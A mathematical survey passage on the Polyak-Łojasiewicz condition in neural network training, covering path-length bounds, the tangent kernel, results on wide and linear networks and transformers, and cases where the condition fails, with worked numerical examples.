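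For linear least squares, the length of the flow's path has a much smaller bound of 1 + 2.5√(log κ) times the distance to S, or about 12 times at κ = 10⁸. The same paper shows that the dependence on κ cannot be improved when the number of parameters is unrestricted. The flow's path also has finite length when the loss is convex but not PL, but the known general bound grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For some convex functions in the plane, the flow spirals around the minimum infinitely many times.

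### The start and S do not determine the limit

One might hope that a run with a short path ends at the minimiser nearest to its start. PL does not imply this. Compare the two losses

v²/2 and (1/2)v²(1 + u²).

Both losses are zero exactly on the u axis and satisfy the PL condition on the whole plane with best constant μ = 1. From (1, 1), gradient flow on v²/2 goes straight down to (1, 0), the nearest minimiser. On the other loss, the valley narrows as |u| grows, so the gradient also has a component along u, and the flow drifts towards u = 0 as it descends, ending near (0.753, 0). The start, the set of minimisers S and the PL constant are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only these three can predict the limit.

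The same example shows that a run can move away from a minimiser. The distance to the minimiser (3, 0) is 2.236 at (1, 1) and 2.247 at the end of the flow on the second loss. Convexity would prevent this, because it gives ∇f(w)·(w − w*) ≥ f(w) − f* for every minimiser w*, so the descent direction always points partly towards all of them. The PL inequality bounds the size of the gradient but does not constrain its direction. A run can move away from even a unique minimiser, as the spiral function in the previous section showed when its flow first moved outwards.

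Step size also affects the limit. For the loss (1/2)(uv − 1)², the limit of gradient flow is easy to calculate because u² − v² stays constant. Multiplying du/dt = −v(uv − 1) by u and dv/dt = −u(uv − 1) by v gives the same result, so u² and v² change at the same rate. Starting from (2, 0), the flow keeps u² − v² = 4 and stops where uv = 1, so u² = 2 + √5 at the limit.

Gradient descent only approximately preserves u² − v². Each step multiplies it by 1 − η²(uv − 1)², so larger steps shrink it more, mostly at the beginning while the error is large.

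| From (2, 0) | End point | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest minimiser | (2.107, 0.475) | 0.487 |
| Gradient flow | (2.058, 0.486) | 0.489 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | (2.044, 0.489) | 0.491 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.2 | (2.020, 0.495) | 0.496 |

The PL ratio u² + v² never drops below 4 along the flow, and the starting loss is 0.5, so the path-length bound is √(2 × 0.5/4) = 0.5. The actual displacement is 0.489, so the bound is nearly tight here.

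Even when the displacement is nearly minimal, a run can end well away from the nearest minimiser. The flow's end point is only about 0.6% further from the start than the nearest minimiser is, but the two points are 0.05 apart, a tenth of the whole displacement. If S is flat, then by Pythagoras's theorem a run that ends 10% further from its start than necessary can end almost half as far from the nearest minimiser as the start was. The bound of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi therefore limits how far the parameters move, but restricts much less which minimiser they reach.

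### The end-point map

For a globally PL loss, the end-point map π is continuous, so small changes to the starting point of gradient flow cause only small changes to its limit. Ben Nejma derives this from the path-length bound. At time t, the flow from any starting point in a bounded region is within a fixed multiple of e^(−μt) of its limit, so convergence is uniform on that region. The position at time t depends continuously on the starting point, and a uniform limit of continuous maps is continuous.

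Suppose we add a small vector v to the parameters at a minimiser w*. To first order, the flow turns v into e^(−tH)v after time t, where H is the Hessian at w*, so the component of v along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by e^(−λt). Eigenvectors perpendicular to S have λ ≥ μ, so the part of v in those directions decays exponentially, while the part tangent to S, where λ = 0, does not change. The derivative of π at w* is therefore the orthogonal projection onto the directions tangent to S.

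For the loss (1/2)(uv − 1)², gradient flow conserves u² − v², which is zero at the minimiser (1, 1). Moving the parameters from there to (1.1, 1.1), across the valley of minimisers, leaves u² − v² at zero, and the flow returns to (1, 1). Moving them instead to (1.1, 0.9), almost along the valley, changes u² − v² to 0.4, and the flow ends near (1.104, 0.905), correcting the small error in uv but keeping nearly all of the displacement.

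For gradient descent, the corresponding factors are 1 − ηλ. They equal 1 along S, which is why the contraction argument failed. Under PL the iterates still converge, because the gradient has no component along S to first order and the remaining gradient vanishes as the loss approaches its minimum. But gradient descent does not correct a displacement along S, so in stochastic gradient methods, noise that keeps pushing the parameters in those directions can add up to a long drift.

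Boumal and colleagues show that for an infinitely differentiable, globally PL loss, π is also infinitely differentiable, and the starting points that lead to a given minimiser form a smooth surface of dimension p minus the dimension of S. If the loss of a model with a million parameters and 50,000 outputs satisfied these assumptions, this surface would have at most 50,000 dimensions, so two starting points drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never lead to the same minimiser.

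Ben Nejma proves that if a loss is twice continuously differentiable, globally PL and not constant, then every point of the minimiser set S is the limit of a gradient flow that starts outside S. Showing that training tends to reach some minimisers rather than others therefore requires something besides PL, such as the distribution of starting points or a special property of the model.

π can be discontinuous when PL holds only in part of the space. For example, the flow on (1/2)(uv − 1)² never changes the sign of u + v. From (1, −0.99) it ends near (1, 1), and from (1, −1.01) it ends near (−1, −1), on the other branch of the hyperbola uv = 1. The starting points are 0.02 apart, but the limits are about 2.8 apart. The line u + v = 0 separates the two starting points, and the flow from any point on this line converges to the saddle at the origin, where PL fails.

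### Least squares and the minimum-norm solution

In linear least squares, the limit is the solution nearest to the starting point w(0). The gradient of (1/2)||Aw − b||² is Aᵀ(Aw − b), a combination of the rows of A. Every step therefore lies in the space spanned by those rows, and the part of w(0) perpendicular to that space never changes. Solutions differ from one another only in their perpendicular part, so the nearest one is the one that has the same perpendicular part as w(0). Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, and Gupta and colleagues, both use this as the model case for their more general questions.

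If the run starts from zero, the nearest solution is the one with the smallest norm. For the single equation w1 + 2w2 = 5, that is (1, 2), with norm about 2.24. The solution (5, 0) fits equally well but has norm 5. Unlike in the example with uv, gradient descent reaches the same limit with any step size for which it converges, and so does gradient flow.

But the minimum-norm solution depends on the coordinates. Suppose we write w2 = 3s and run gradient descent on w1 and s. The equation becomes w1 + 6s = 5. The model can still represent the same functions, and PL still holds. Starting from zero, gradient descent now ends at w1 = 0.135 and s = 0.811, which is (0.135, 2.43) in the old coordinates. Gradient descent changes each coordinate in proportion to its effect on the output, so after the rescaling, more of the fit comes from changing w2.

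### Equal training loss, different predictions

The choice of minimiser matters only if it changes what the model predicts. If a model multiplies its input by uv, every point on the hyperbola uv = 1 represents the same function, so the predictions are the same even though gradient descent and gradient flow end at different points. But in the last example, rescaling w2 changes the prediction on the new input (1, 0) from 1 to 0.135.

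Minimisers can also give different predictions in a network with one hidden unit, v·tanh(ux). Suppose its only training example is x = 1 with target 0.5. The parameters (u, v) = (0.549, 1) and (2, 0.519) both fit it up to rounding, but at x = 3 the first pair predicts 0.929 and the second 0.519. The loss is PL near both, and the PL ratio tends to 0.81 at the first and 0.93 at the second, so the convergence rates are similar. The training loss and the PL constant can't be used to determine which prediction is better, because that depends on the process that generated the data.

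If a model's output on a new input changes by at most B per unit of distance in parameter space, then training changes that output by at most B times the path length. A short path therefore keeps the trained model's output on that input close to the untrained model's. Whether this helps depends on whether the untrained model's output was a sensible starting point.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi suggested that short paths might help explain why large models trained by gradient descent avoid overfitting, but their theorems concern the training error and the distance travelled. Gupta and colleagues likewise left the statistical consequences of their bounds as an open question. They noted that an algorithm has proven guarantees on new data if its output changes little when one training example changes, and they expected short paths to bring similar benefits. A proof would have to relate the paths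 of two runs on slightly different datasets, whereas these bounds limit the length of each path separately.

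## When neural networks satisfy the condition

The bounds on the parameters' path assume the PL inequality. For a neural network, one has to derive that inequality from the architecture, the data and the starting weights. With the squared loss, this reduces to analyzing the eigenvalues of the n-by-n tangent kernel matrix K(w) = DF(w)DF(w)ᵀ.

### The tangent kernel as a local PL constant

The entry of K(w) in row i and column j is the inner product of the gradients of outputs i and j. It measures how fast output j changes when the parameters move along the gradient of output i. Write r = F(w) − y for the vector of errors. Since ∇f(w) = DF(w)ᵀr,

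(1/2)||∇f(w)||² = (1/2)rᵀK(w)r ≥ (1/2)λmin(K(w))||r||² = λmin(K(w)) f(w),

where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue. If λmin(K(w)) is at least μ > 0 throughout a region, then (1/2)||∇f(w)||² ≥ μf(w) there. Liu and colleagues call this inequality PL*. It is the PL inequality with f* replaced by zero, so the two agree when the model can interpolate its data. If it cannot, PL* fails at any minimiser, where the gradient vanishes but the loss is positive.

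For the model uv, K is the single number u² + v², the PL ratio found earlier. For the two outputs (v − u², v), whose summed squared error is not PL, λmin is about 2u² near the origin and zero at the origin.

The kernel bound can be loose. The ratio (1/2)||∇f||²/f is an average of the eigenvalues of K, weighted by the squared components of r along the eigenvectors. Errors that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues shrink much faster than the rate given by λmin. But no better bound can hold for every choice of targets. If K(w) is singular, Liu and colleagues choose y so that F(w) − y is a non-zero vector that K(w) sends to zero. The gradient at w is then zero while the loss is positive.

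### Counting parameters

K(w) is singular exactly when the n rows of DF(w) are linearly dependent. The rows are always dependent when the network has fewer parameters than outputs. For example, the CIFAR-10 network has 410,880 parameters and 500,000 outputs, so its kernel has at least 89,120 zero eigenvalues at every w.

When p > n, dependence is rare because an n-by-p matrix has to satisfy p − n + 1 independent equations to lose full rank. The points where K is singular should therefore form a set of dimension n − 1. For a million parameters and 50,000 outputs, that is a 49,999-dimensional set in a million-dimensional space. For uv, it is a single point, the origin. Liu and colleagues conclude that overparameterised losses should satisfy PL* on most of the parameter space if μ is small enough.

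This is a heuristic, since it treats DF as a generic matrix, and the structure of a network can make its rows dependent more often. It also gives no value for μ. As a rough guide, Liu and colleagues quote a result for matrices with independent Gaussian entries. The expected logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of K is below

2 log(p/(p − n + 1)) + 5.

With p = 1,000,000 and n = 50,000, the bound is about 5.1, which corresponds to a ratio of about 160. With p = 50,001, only one more parameter than outputs, the bound rises to 25.3 and the ratio to about 90 billion. Extra parameters therefore improve the conditioning as well as making a solution possible.

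For models that nearly interpolate, Liu and colleagues require PL* only where the loss is at least some ε. Gradient descent then brings the loss below ε at the same exponential rate. When p < n, however, λmin is zero, so the kernel bound cannot establish even this weaker condition. One would have to show that the errors avoid the kernel's null directions.

### Why the parameters stay where the inequality holds

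A bound on λmin in some region is useful only if training stays in that region. The path-length bound shows that gradient flow stays in the ball of radius R around the starting point w(0) if PL* holds there with constant μ and R > √(2f(w(0))/μ).

1. While gradient flow is inside the ball, the path-length bound limits the distance it has travelled to √(2f(w(0))/μ).
2. Since this is less than R, the flow never reaches the boundary, and PL* applies to it at all times.
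3. The loss therefore decays at least as fast as e^(−2μt), and the flow converges to a point of the ball where the loss is zero.

The argument proves that a solution exists rather than assuming it. In *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, Chatterjee (2026) states the criterion in this form for any non-negative, twice continuously differentiable loss.

A step of gradient descent could jump out of the ball, so Chatterjee argues by induction. If the iterates so far lie in the ball, a limit on the step size keeps the next one within 2R of the start. A bound on second derivatives in that larger ball limits the second-order error, so each step lowers the loss by at least (1 − ε)η||∇f||² for a small ε. Adding up the steps gives a total distance of at most √(2f(w(0))/μ)/(1 − ε), which is still below R if ε is small enough, so the next iterate is in the ball too.

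The loss (1/2)(uv − 1)² equals 0.5 at the starting point (3, 0). In the ball of radius 0.5 around it, the point closest to the origin is (2.5, 0), so K = u² + v² is at least 6.25. The criterion requires a radius above √(2 × 0.5/6.25) = 0.4, which 0.5 satisfies, so an exact solution must lie within 0.5 of the start. Gradient flow ends near (3.018, 0.331), 0.332 from the start.

The test fails from (2, 0) because it requires a radius R with R(2 − R) > 1, and R(2 − R) never exceeds 1. Yet the earlier run from (2, 0) converged in a few steps. The test can fail even when a run converges because it uses the lowest value of K anywhere in the ball, including at points the run never reaches.

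Liu and colleagues require a larger radius, 2B||F(w(0)) − y||/μ, where B bounds the norm of DF. This radius is at least twice √(2f(w(0))/μ), and no ball around (3, 0) satisfies the requirement.

### Wide networks

Applying this argument to a network requires showing that λmin is positive at the start and stays positive throughout the ball. Liu and colleagues show this for fully connected networks with ℓ hidden layers of at least m units each. They draw the weights from a standard Gaussian and divide the input to each layer by the square root of the previous layer's width.

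As the width m grows, the kernel K(w(0)) at the starting point approaches a fixed matrix. Earlier work proved that this matrix is positive definite unless the training data are degenerate, as when two inputs coincide and give DF two identical rows. Therefore, with high probability, a wide network starts with λmin(K(w(0))) = λ0 > 0.

A network with one hidden layer and a single input x shows why the kernel changes little when the width m is large. Its output is (1/√m) Σ aⱼσ(bⱼx). Each of the 2m first derivatives is of order 1/√m, so their squares add up to a kernel of order 1. The nonzero second derivatives are also of order 1/√m, but each involves only the weights aⱼ and bⱼ of a single hidden unit. The output's Hessian therefore consists of m diagonal 2-by-2 blocks, and its largest eigenvalue is that of the largest block, roughly 1/√m. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues use an earlier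 theorem that bounds the Hessian's norm by R^(3ℓ)/√m in a ball of radius R, up to constants and logarithms.

Suppose the Hessian of every output has norm at most h in the ball. Each row of DF then changes by at most hR, the whole matrix by at most √n·hR, and the kernel by at most 2B√n·hR. So

λmin(K(w)) ≥ λ0 − 2B√n·hR.

The radius that containment requires does not grow with m, because neither the starting errors nor B does. As m increases, h shrinks and the right-hand side approaches λ0. For any μ below λ0, a wide enough network therefore satisfies PL* in the whole ball, and gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches an exact fit. The total distance travelled stays of order 1, but it is spread across the parameters, so each moves by only about 1/√m.

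With a linear output layer, the required width is of order

n / (μ^(6ℓ+2)(λ0 − μ)²).

For a network with one hidden layer, n = 1,000 and μ = λ0/2, the theorem's lower bound on width, ignoring constants and logarithms, is about a million units if λ0 = 1 and about 10¹⁶ if λ0 = 0.1. The theorem explains why width helps, but it guarantees the condition only at widths far larger than those people use. The proof assumes twice-differentiable activations, though Liu and colleagues expect the result to hold for ReLU too. They also extend it to convolutional and residual networks.

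The idea dates from 2018, and *From Sublinear to Linear* (Aich, Aich and Wade, 2025) summarises its early history. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that the function computed by an infinitely wide network evolves by gradient descent with respect to a tangent kernel, and linked convergence with the kernel's positive definiteness. Simon Du and co-authors proved linear convergence for sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks, at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue of a related matrix. In 2019, Du and different co-authors studied deep residual networks, and Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Zhao Song studied multi-layer networks whose width is polynomial in the size of the problem.

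### Must the kernel stay nearly constant?

A common objection is that these theorems cover only networks that barely change during training. If K stays almost constant, the network behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters and keeps the features it had at random initialisation, which researchers call lazy training. Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent For Overparametrized Linear Models*, cite evidence that networks trained this way perform substantially worse on new data.

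The objection applies to the wide-network proof but not to the PL argument, which needs only a lower bound on λmin along the path. For example, gradient flow on (1/2)(uv − 1)² from (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1), and the kernel K rises from 0.5 to 2 on the way. The loss still falls at least as fast as e^(−t) because K never drops below 0.5.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a wide network with a nonlinear function applied to its output. The kernel is no longer nearly constant, because each entry now contains the function's slopes. But if the slope is always at least ρ, then λmin is at least ρ² times its value without the function, so PL* still holds.

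Gradient flow can converge without a uniform lower bound on the ratio (1/2)||∇f||²/f. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) uses the fact that the loss at time t equals the starting loss times e^(−2at), where a is the average of this ratio over the path so far. The ratio can be tiny at some points on the path, as long as the average does not become too small.

### Fixed width and linearly independent inputs

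Chatterjee applies the ball criterion to networks of any fixed width, even one unit per layer, but the input vectors must be linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions. The network has one output and smooth, strictly increasing activations that are zero at zero.

The lower bound comes from the first layer alone. The derivative of the output with respect to the weight from input coordinate s to unit j is x_s·q_j(x), where q_j(x) is the sensitivity of the output to that unit's total input. If X is the matrix whose columns are the inputs, then

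λmin(K(w)) ≥ λmin(XᵀX) · Σⱼ minᵢ q_j(xᵢ)².

Linear independence makes the first factor positive. The second could still be zero, because q_j is a sum of products of later weights and slopes, and these products could cancel. Chatterjee prevents this by starting with positive weights in every layer after the first.

The first layer and the biases start at zero, so every output starts at zero and the initial loss is (1/2)||y||² however large the output weights are. Multiplying the output weights by 10 multiplies the lower bound on λmin by about 100 and divides the required radius by about 10. With large enough output weights, a ball of the required radius fits inside one where the hidden weights remain positive, and the criterion holds.

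The theorem requires linearly independent inputs, which severely restricts the data it covers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the theorem could cover at most 3,072 of the 50,000 training images. Even a single hidden unit can fit arbitrary targets when the inputs are linearly independent, so the theorem's contribution is to show that gradient descent finds such a fit. The result also remains within the lazy regime. Large output weights let the network fit its data while the parameters stay close to their starting values, and Chatterjee describes the proof as in the spirit of lazy training.

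For ordinary Gaussian initialisation, Chatterjee proves only that convergence has positive probability. The proof's lower bound on that probability is exponentially small in the number of parameters after the first layer.

The positive start also worked well in small experiments on synthetic data. Chatterjee trained networks with two hidden layers of five units for 4,000 steps, with five random seeds. The loss fell exponentially over several orders of magnitude from the positive start, but did not consistently reach zero from standard Gaussian starts. With ten units per layer, training from Gaussian starts improved but could still be noticeably slower.

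### Linear networks outside the lazy regime

In two-layer linear networks, a conservation law can replace the requirement that the parameters stay near their start. Such a network computes the product W = W1W2ᵀ of two weight matrices. Xu and colleagues assume that the loss, as a function of W, is smooth and strongly convex with constant μ. As a function of the two factors it has no global PL constant, because the gradient vanishes when both are zero. At any other point they prove PL with the local constant

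μ(σmin(W1)² + σmin(W2)²),

where σmin is the smallest singular value. When both factors are single numbers and μ = 1, this is u² + v².

Gradient flow keeps W1ᵀW1 − W2ᵀW2 constant. In the two-parameter case this is u² − v², and

u² + v² = √((u² − v²)² + 4u²v²) ≥ |u² − v²|.

This is why the PL ratio never dropped below 4 along the flow from (2, 0). For matrices, Xu and colleagues derive a similar lower bound, α1, from the starting weights. They show that gradient descent changes the conserved matrix only slightly if the initial step size is small. α1 is positive with probability one if the hidden width is at least the number of inputs plus the number of outputs and the starting weights come from a continuous distribution.

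Let α2 be the matching upper bound, built from the largest singular values. Factorising W multiplies the condition number near a minimum by at most about α2/α1, whereas earlier analyses gave the square of this ratio. If α2/α1 = 10, the bound on the increase is a factor of about 10 instead of 100. For suitably scaled Gaussian weights, the ratio tends to 1 as the width grows.

The analysis also suggests a step-size schedule. The bound on curvature along the path contains terms that shrink with the loss, so later steps can be longer. Xu and colleagues let the step size grow by a factor of up to √(1 + η²) per step, where η is the initial step size, but never above the reciprocal of the current curvature bound. They tested this on synthetic regression problems with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, using networks with 500 to 4,000 hidden units and 30 runs per setting. The schedule converged faster than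 both a schedule from 2023 and backtracking line search, which tries several step sizes at each iteration. The predicted bounds followed the measured losses closely.

Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, assume only that the loss is smooth and PL as a function of the product. They divide the product by the width, so both layers change during training however wide the network is. Their convergence rate depends on a quantity g that stays constant during training, which they compute from the covariance of the starting weights across hidden units. For a single unit with weights u and v, g = |u² − v²|, which is the bound above. If all the starting weights are independent with variance σ², then g is close to 2σ² in a wide network.

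The required width is proportional to the rank of the covariance of the distribution the weights are drawn from, plus a term for the probability of failure. It does not depend on the number of training examples. The condition g > 0 is sufficient but not necessary for convergence, since the flow from (0.5, 0.5) converges even though g is zero there.

### Finite-width nonlinear networks

Aich and colleagues study fully connected networks with smooth activations and finite width. They divide the squared loss, and hence the kernel, by n. If the kernel changes by at most c per unit of distance within distance R of the start, its smallest eigenvalue in that region is at least λ0 − cR. If this bound is positive, it is a PL constant for the region.

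Their theorem assumes that gradient descent with a fixed step size stays in the region. The wide-network theorem derives this, so the finite-width result is weaker than it first appears. For gradient flow, combining the two arguments would fill the gap when the initial loss is small. Containment requires R²(λ0 − cR) > 2f(w(0)). The left-hand side is largest at R = 2λ0/(3c), so a suitable radius exists if

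f(w(0)) < 2λ0³/(27c²),

provided the bound on the kernel's change holds that far out.

The table compares the guarantees. In the rows for linear networks, μ and κ refer to the loss as a function of the product W.

| Result | Guaranteed decay of the loss | Hidden width |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | (1 − ημ)^k, for any μ below λ0 | of order n/(μ^(6ℓ+2)(λ0 − μ)²) |
| Chatterjee | (1 − 2(1 − ε)ημ)^k | any |
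| Xu and colleagues | exponential, with best factor about 1 − α1/(κα2) per step near a minimum | inputs plus outputs is enough |
| Zhang and Peyré | e^(−2μgt) for gradient flow | proportional to the rank of the weights' covariance |
| Aich and colleagues | (1 − η(λ0 − cR))^k, towards the lowest loss in the region | of order the depth cubed, for the region to exist |

Aich and colleagues also measured the quantities in their theorem. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 512 units to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s on 11,982 images, using full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.001. On a fixed subset of 100 images, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue fell from 0.079 to 0.062, mostly in the first 15 steps, and then stayed almost constant. Between steps 20 and 200, the PL ratio was at least 6.87.

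The subset makes the kernel look better conditioned than it is. Adding images can only lower the smallest eigenvalue of K, and the theorem divides K by 11,982, not by 100, so the eigenvalue for the full dataset was at most about 0.0005 at the end of training. With that constant, the theorem would take more than four million steps to guarantee a tenfold reduction in the loss. In the run, the gap between the loss and its final value shrank by about 1.5% per step, or tenfold in about 150 steps. The measured PL ratio, unlike the smallest eigenvalue, accounts for this speed. The ratio is higher partly because Aich and colleagues used the final loss, 0.049, in place of the minimum.

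With 1,024 units per layer and the same step size, the parameters moved about ten times as far, and the subset eigenvalue fell by 83%. The network still reached a loss of 0.065. When the step size was halved, the distance the parameters moved dropped from 1.87 to 0.16, the eigenvalue fell by only 26%, and the final loss was 0.053. So a large change in the kernel weakened the guarantee without preventing training.

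### Residual networks and transformers

Recent theorems on transformers, the architecture behind large language models, have a similar structure. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier analysis of residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. With infinitely many layers, a differential equation describes the successive corrections. The layers are also infinitely wide, each described by a probability distribution over attention parameters.

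For attention models, gradient flow provably converges linearly to a global minimiser if the initial loss is small enough and the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the value matrices is positive at the start. The value matrices determine what each attention head passes on. In the ball argument, a smaller initial loss means a smaller radius, so the kernel can change less and is less likely to degenerate.

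Barboni and colleagues also characterise when the attention kernel is positive. Each training sequence defines a log-sum-exp function of its tokens, and no nontrivial linear combination of these functions may be affine. This holds with probability one when the tokens are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, and the results do not depend on the number of tokens. The model fixes the key matrix and adds a bias to the queries. The theorem concerns the infinite limit, so it does not give a width or depth at which a real transformer would qualify.

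In *Genericity of Polyak-Lojasiewicz Inequalities for Entropic Mean-Field Neural ODEs*, Daudin and Delarue (2025) study residual networks with a continuum of layers, whose loss includes an entropy penalty on the distribution of parameters. They prove that, for an open and dense set of data distributions, the penalised loss has a unique stable global minimiser and satisfies a local PL inequality near it. Exponential convergence can follow if training starts close enough to that minimiser. However, the penalty changes the problem, because the minimiser is now unique and need not interpolate the data.

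Zhang and Peyré obtain linear convergence for deep linear residual networks of finite or continuous depth, but only if the products of the layers before and after each point in the network stay well conditioned during training. They explain that this conditioning is not guaranteed.

Other proofs cover transformers trained on one narrow task, and in these PL holds only during part of training or in part of the parameter space. In *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026), where the model writes out intermediate steps, the inequality holds only after an initial phase of training, which needs a separate analysis. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reduces the training loss to a function of two numbers and proves PL in a region of the plane of those two numbers, which gives a linear convergence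 rate there.

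## Where neural networks violate the condition

Proofs that a network satisfies PL usually cover only a region around the starting point, and most assume the squared loss and a positive-definite tangent kernel. Outside these assumptions, PL can fail at saddles, near some minima, or because no minimiser exists. Training can also violate the step-size assumption of the convergence proof even when PL holds.

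### Stationary points that are not minimisers

No standard feedforward network with differentiable activations satisfies PL on its whole parameter space. If all the weights are zero and the output bias is the mean of the targets, the network predicts the mean for every input. The derivative of the squared loss with respect to the output bias is the sum of the errors, which is zero. The last hidden layer takes the same values for every input, so the derivatives with respect to the output weights are multiples of that sum and are also zero. All other parameters affect the output only through weights that are zero, so the whole gradient is zero, but the loss is positive unless all the targets are equal. Karimi and colleagues include the failure of global PL for networks among the criticisms of their work.

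PL can still hold where the loss is below its value at such points. For the loss (1/2)(uv − 1)², the saddle at the origin has loss 1/2. Wherever the loss is at most ρ < 1/2, the product uv is at least 1 − √(2ρ), so the PL ratio u² + v² is at least 2(1 − √(2ρ)). This gives μ = 1 for ρ = 1/8, and μ tends to zero as ρ approaches 1/2.

A run that starts near a saddle usually escapes, but the time it takes depends on the network's depth. Under gradient flow on (1/2)(uv − 1)² from (ε, ε), both factors initially grow like εeᵗ, so escape takes a time of about log(1/ε). With three factors, the loss is (1/2)(abc − 1)² and each factor initially grows at a rate equal to its own square, so escape from (ε, ε, ε) takes about 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, these times are about 5 and 100.

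In *Loss landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024) ran stochastic gradient descent on half-space learning, a non-convex classification problem with known saddle points. The gradient norm fell to zero and training stalled while the loss was still large, so no positive μ satisfies the condition throughout that run.

Networks can also have local minima that are not global. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) studies these minima when a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher's output is the sum of k ReLU units with orthonormal weight vectors. The student is also a sum of ReLU units, and its loss is the expected squared error over Gaussian inputs. In earlier experiments by Safran and Shamir, gradient descent often got stuck when the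 student also had k units, much less often with k + 1, and never with k + 2 in students of up to 20 units.

One way to add a unit is to split an existing one with weight vector w into two with weights αw and (1 − α)w, which leaves the output unchanged. If the two units then move in opposite directions, z and −z, their effects on the output cancel to first order. The Gauss-Newton part of the curvature also cancels, leaving only the part of the Hessian that depends on the errors. Safran and colleagues prove that at a non-global minimum this part has a negative eigenvalue for at least one unit, provided that the student has at most k units and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most k. Splitting that unit turns the minimum into a saddle. They ran gradient descent 500 times for each k from 6 to 100, and all the minima they found met the length condition. At each minimum, splitting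 any one of the units would have produced a saddle.

### Singular minima

The extra unit that removes a bad minimum also makes PL fail at global minima where a unit is split. The errors are zero at a global minimum, so the error term of the Hessian vanishes. The Gauss-Newton term also vanishes in the direction that moves the two halves of the split unit apart. The loss is therefore flat to second order in a direction that leaves the set of minimisers S. This violates the Morse-Bott property, which is equivalent to PL wherever second derivatives are continuous.

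Safran and colleagues prove that if the student has more than k units, PL fails in every neighbourhood of every global minimum at which all the student's weight vectors are non-zero. At a global minimum, each student weight vector is a non-negative multiple of one teacher vector, and the multiples assigned to each teacher vector add up to 1. A student with exactly k units therefore has isolated minima, and every Hessian eigenvalue there is at least 1/4 − 1/(2π), about 0.09.

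The smallest case has one teacher unit v and two student units, each equal to v/2. Add εz to one and −εz to the other, where z is a unit vector perpendicular to v. The student's output changes only for inputs in a thin wedge where exactly one of the two units is active. An input falls in that wedge with probability proportional to ε, and the error there is also proportional to ε, so the expected squared error is of order ε³. With the usual factor of 1/2, for small ε,

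f ≈ (4/(3π))ε³, ||∇f|| ≈ (2√2/π)ε², PL ratio ≈ (3/π)ε.

The PL ratio tends to zero at the minimum. The gradient norm scales like f^(2/3), so the Łojasiewicz exponent along this path is 2/3, which corresponds to a loss decay of 1/t³. The flow follows dε/dt ≈ −(2/π)ε², and solving this directly gives a loss of about 1.6/t³.

*Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (2023) proves that when a student with two or more ReLU units learns a single teacher unit, gradient descent from a random start reaches a global minimum with high probability. The loss falls like 1/t³, with matching upper and lower bounds.

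In these two papers, overparameterisation means having more units than the teacher. Both use the expected loss over all inputs, which amounts to infinitely many outputs, so the student is not overparameterised in the sense of p > n. With finitely many training inputs, the PL condition holds very close to most minima. If no training input lies at the kink of a unit, no unit switches on or off for any of these inputs within a small enough ball around the minimum. The outputs are linear in the parameters there, so the loss is a least squares problem, which is PL. The ball shrinks as the dataset grows, because some input is likely to lie closer to a kink.

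Safran and colleagues also look for a weaker property that still holds. They show that the loss curves upwards along most lines leaving a global minimum. The exceptions are displacements that nearly cancel among the units sharing a teacher vector, as εz and −εz do. Their bound contains an error term that could in principle invalidate this result, but they conjecture, with experimental support, that it does not. For functions with a property of this kind, they prove that gradient descent with small random perturbations gets close to the minimum with high probability in high dimension, because the perturbations move it out of the exceptional directions.

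Singular minima also occur in smooth models with finite data. If the target of the model uv is 0 instead of 1, the loss is (1/2)u²v² and S consists of the two axes, which cross at the origin. The PL ratio is still u² + v², but the origin is now a minimiser, and the ratio is zero there. Sontag shows that u²v² satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality with exponent 3/4, which gives a rate of 1/t². Gradient flow on (1/2)u²v² from (1, 1) converges at this rate, with loss (1/2)/(1 + 2t)². Most runs converge faster because the flow conserves u² − v², which keeps the ratio away from zero unless |u| = |v| at the start. From (1, 0.5), the ratio never falls below 0.75 and the loss decays exponentially.

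For the squared loss, exact solutions can be singular only where the tangent kernel K(w) is singular. If K(w) is positive definite at an exact solution, then S is a smooth surface nearby, by the implicit function theorem, and PL holds there. PL therefore still holds near an exact solution with a redundant unit if the other parameters keep the n rows of DF independent.

### Cross-entropy and minimisers at infinity

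Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class. With two classes, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive if the model classifies the example correctly and grows with its confidence in the correct class. The loss is positive for every finite m. If moving in some direction in parameter space increases every margin without limit, the total loss has infimum zero but does not attain it, so the set of minimisers S is empty.

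For the one-parameter loss f(w) = log(1 + e^(−w)), the squared slope shrinks like f², which is too fast for PL. Gradient flow satisfies dw/dt = 1/(1 + eʷ), and from w = 0 the solution is

w + eʷ = t + 1.

For large t this gives w ≈ log t and f ≈ 1/t.

| Time t | Parameter w | Loss | PL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.107 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.0103 | 0.0051 |
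| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |

The parameter moves slowly but without bound, so the path has infinite length and no end point. The Łojasiewicz exponent is 1, just outside the range in which the path length is finite.

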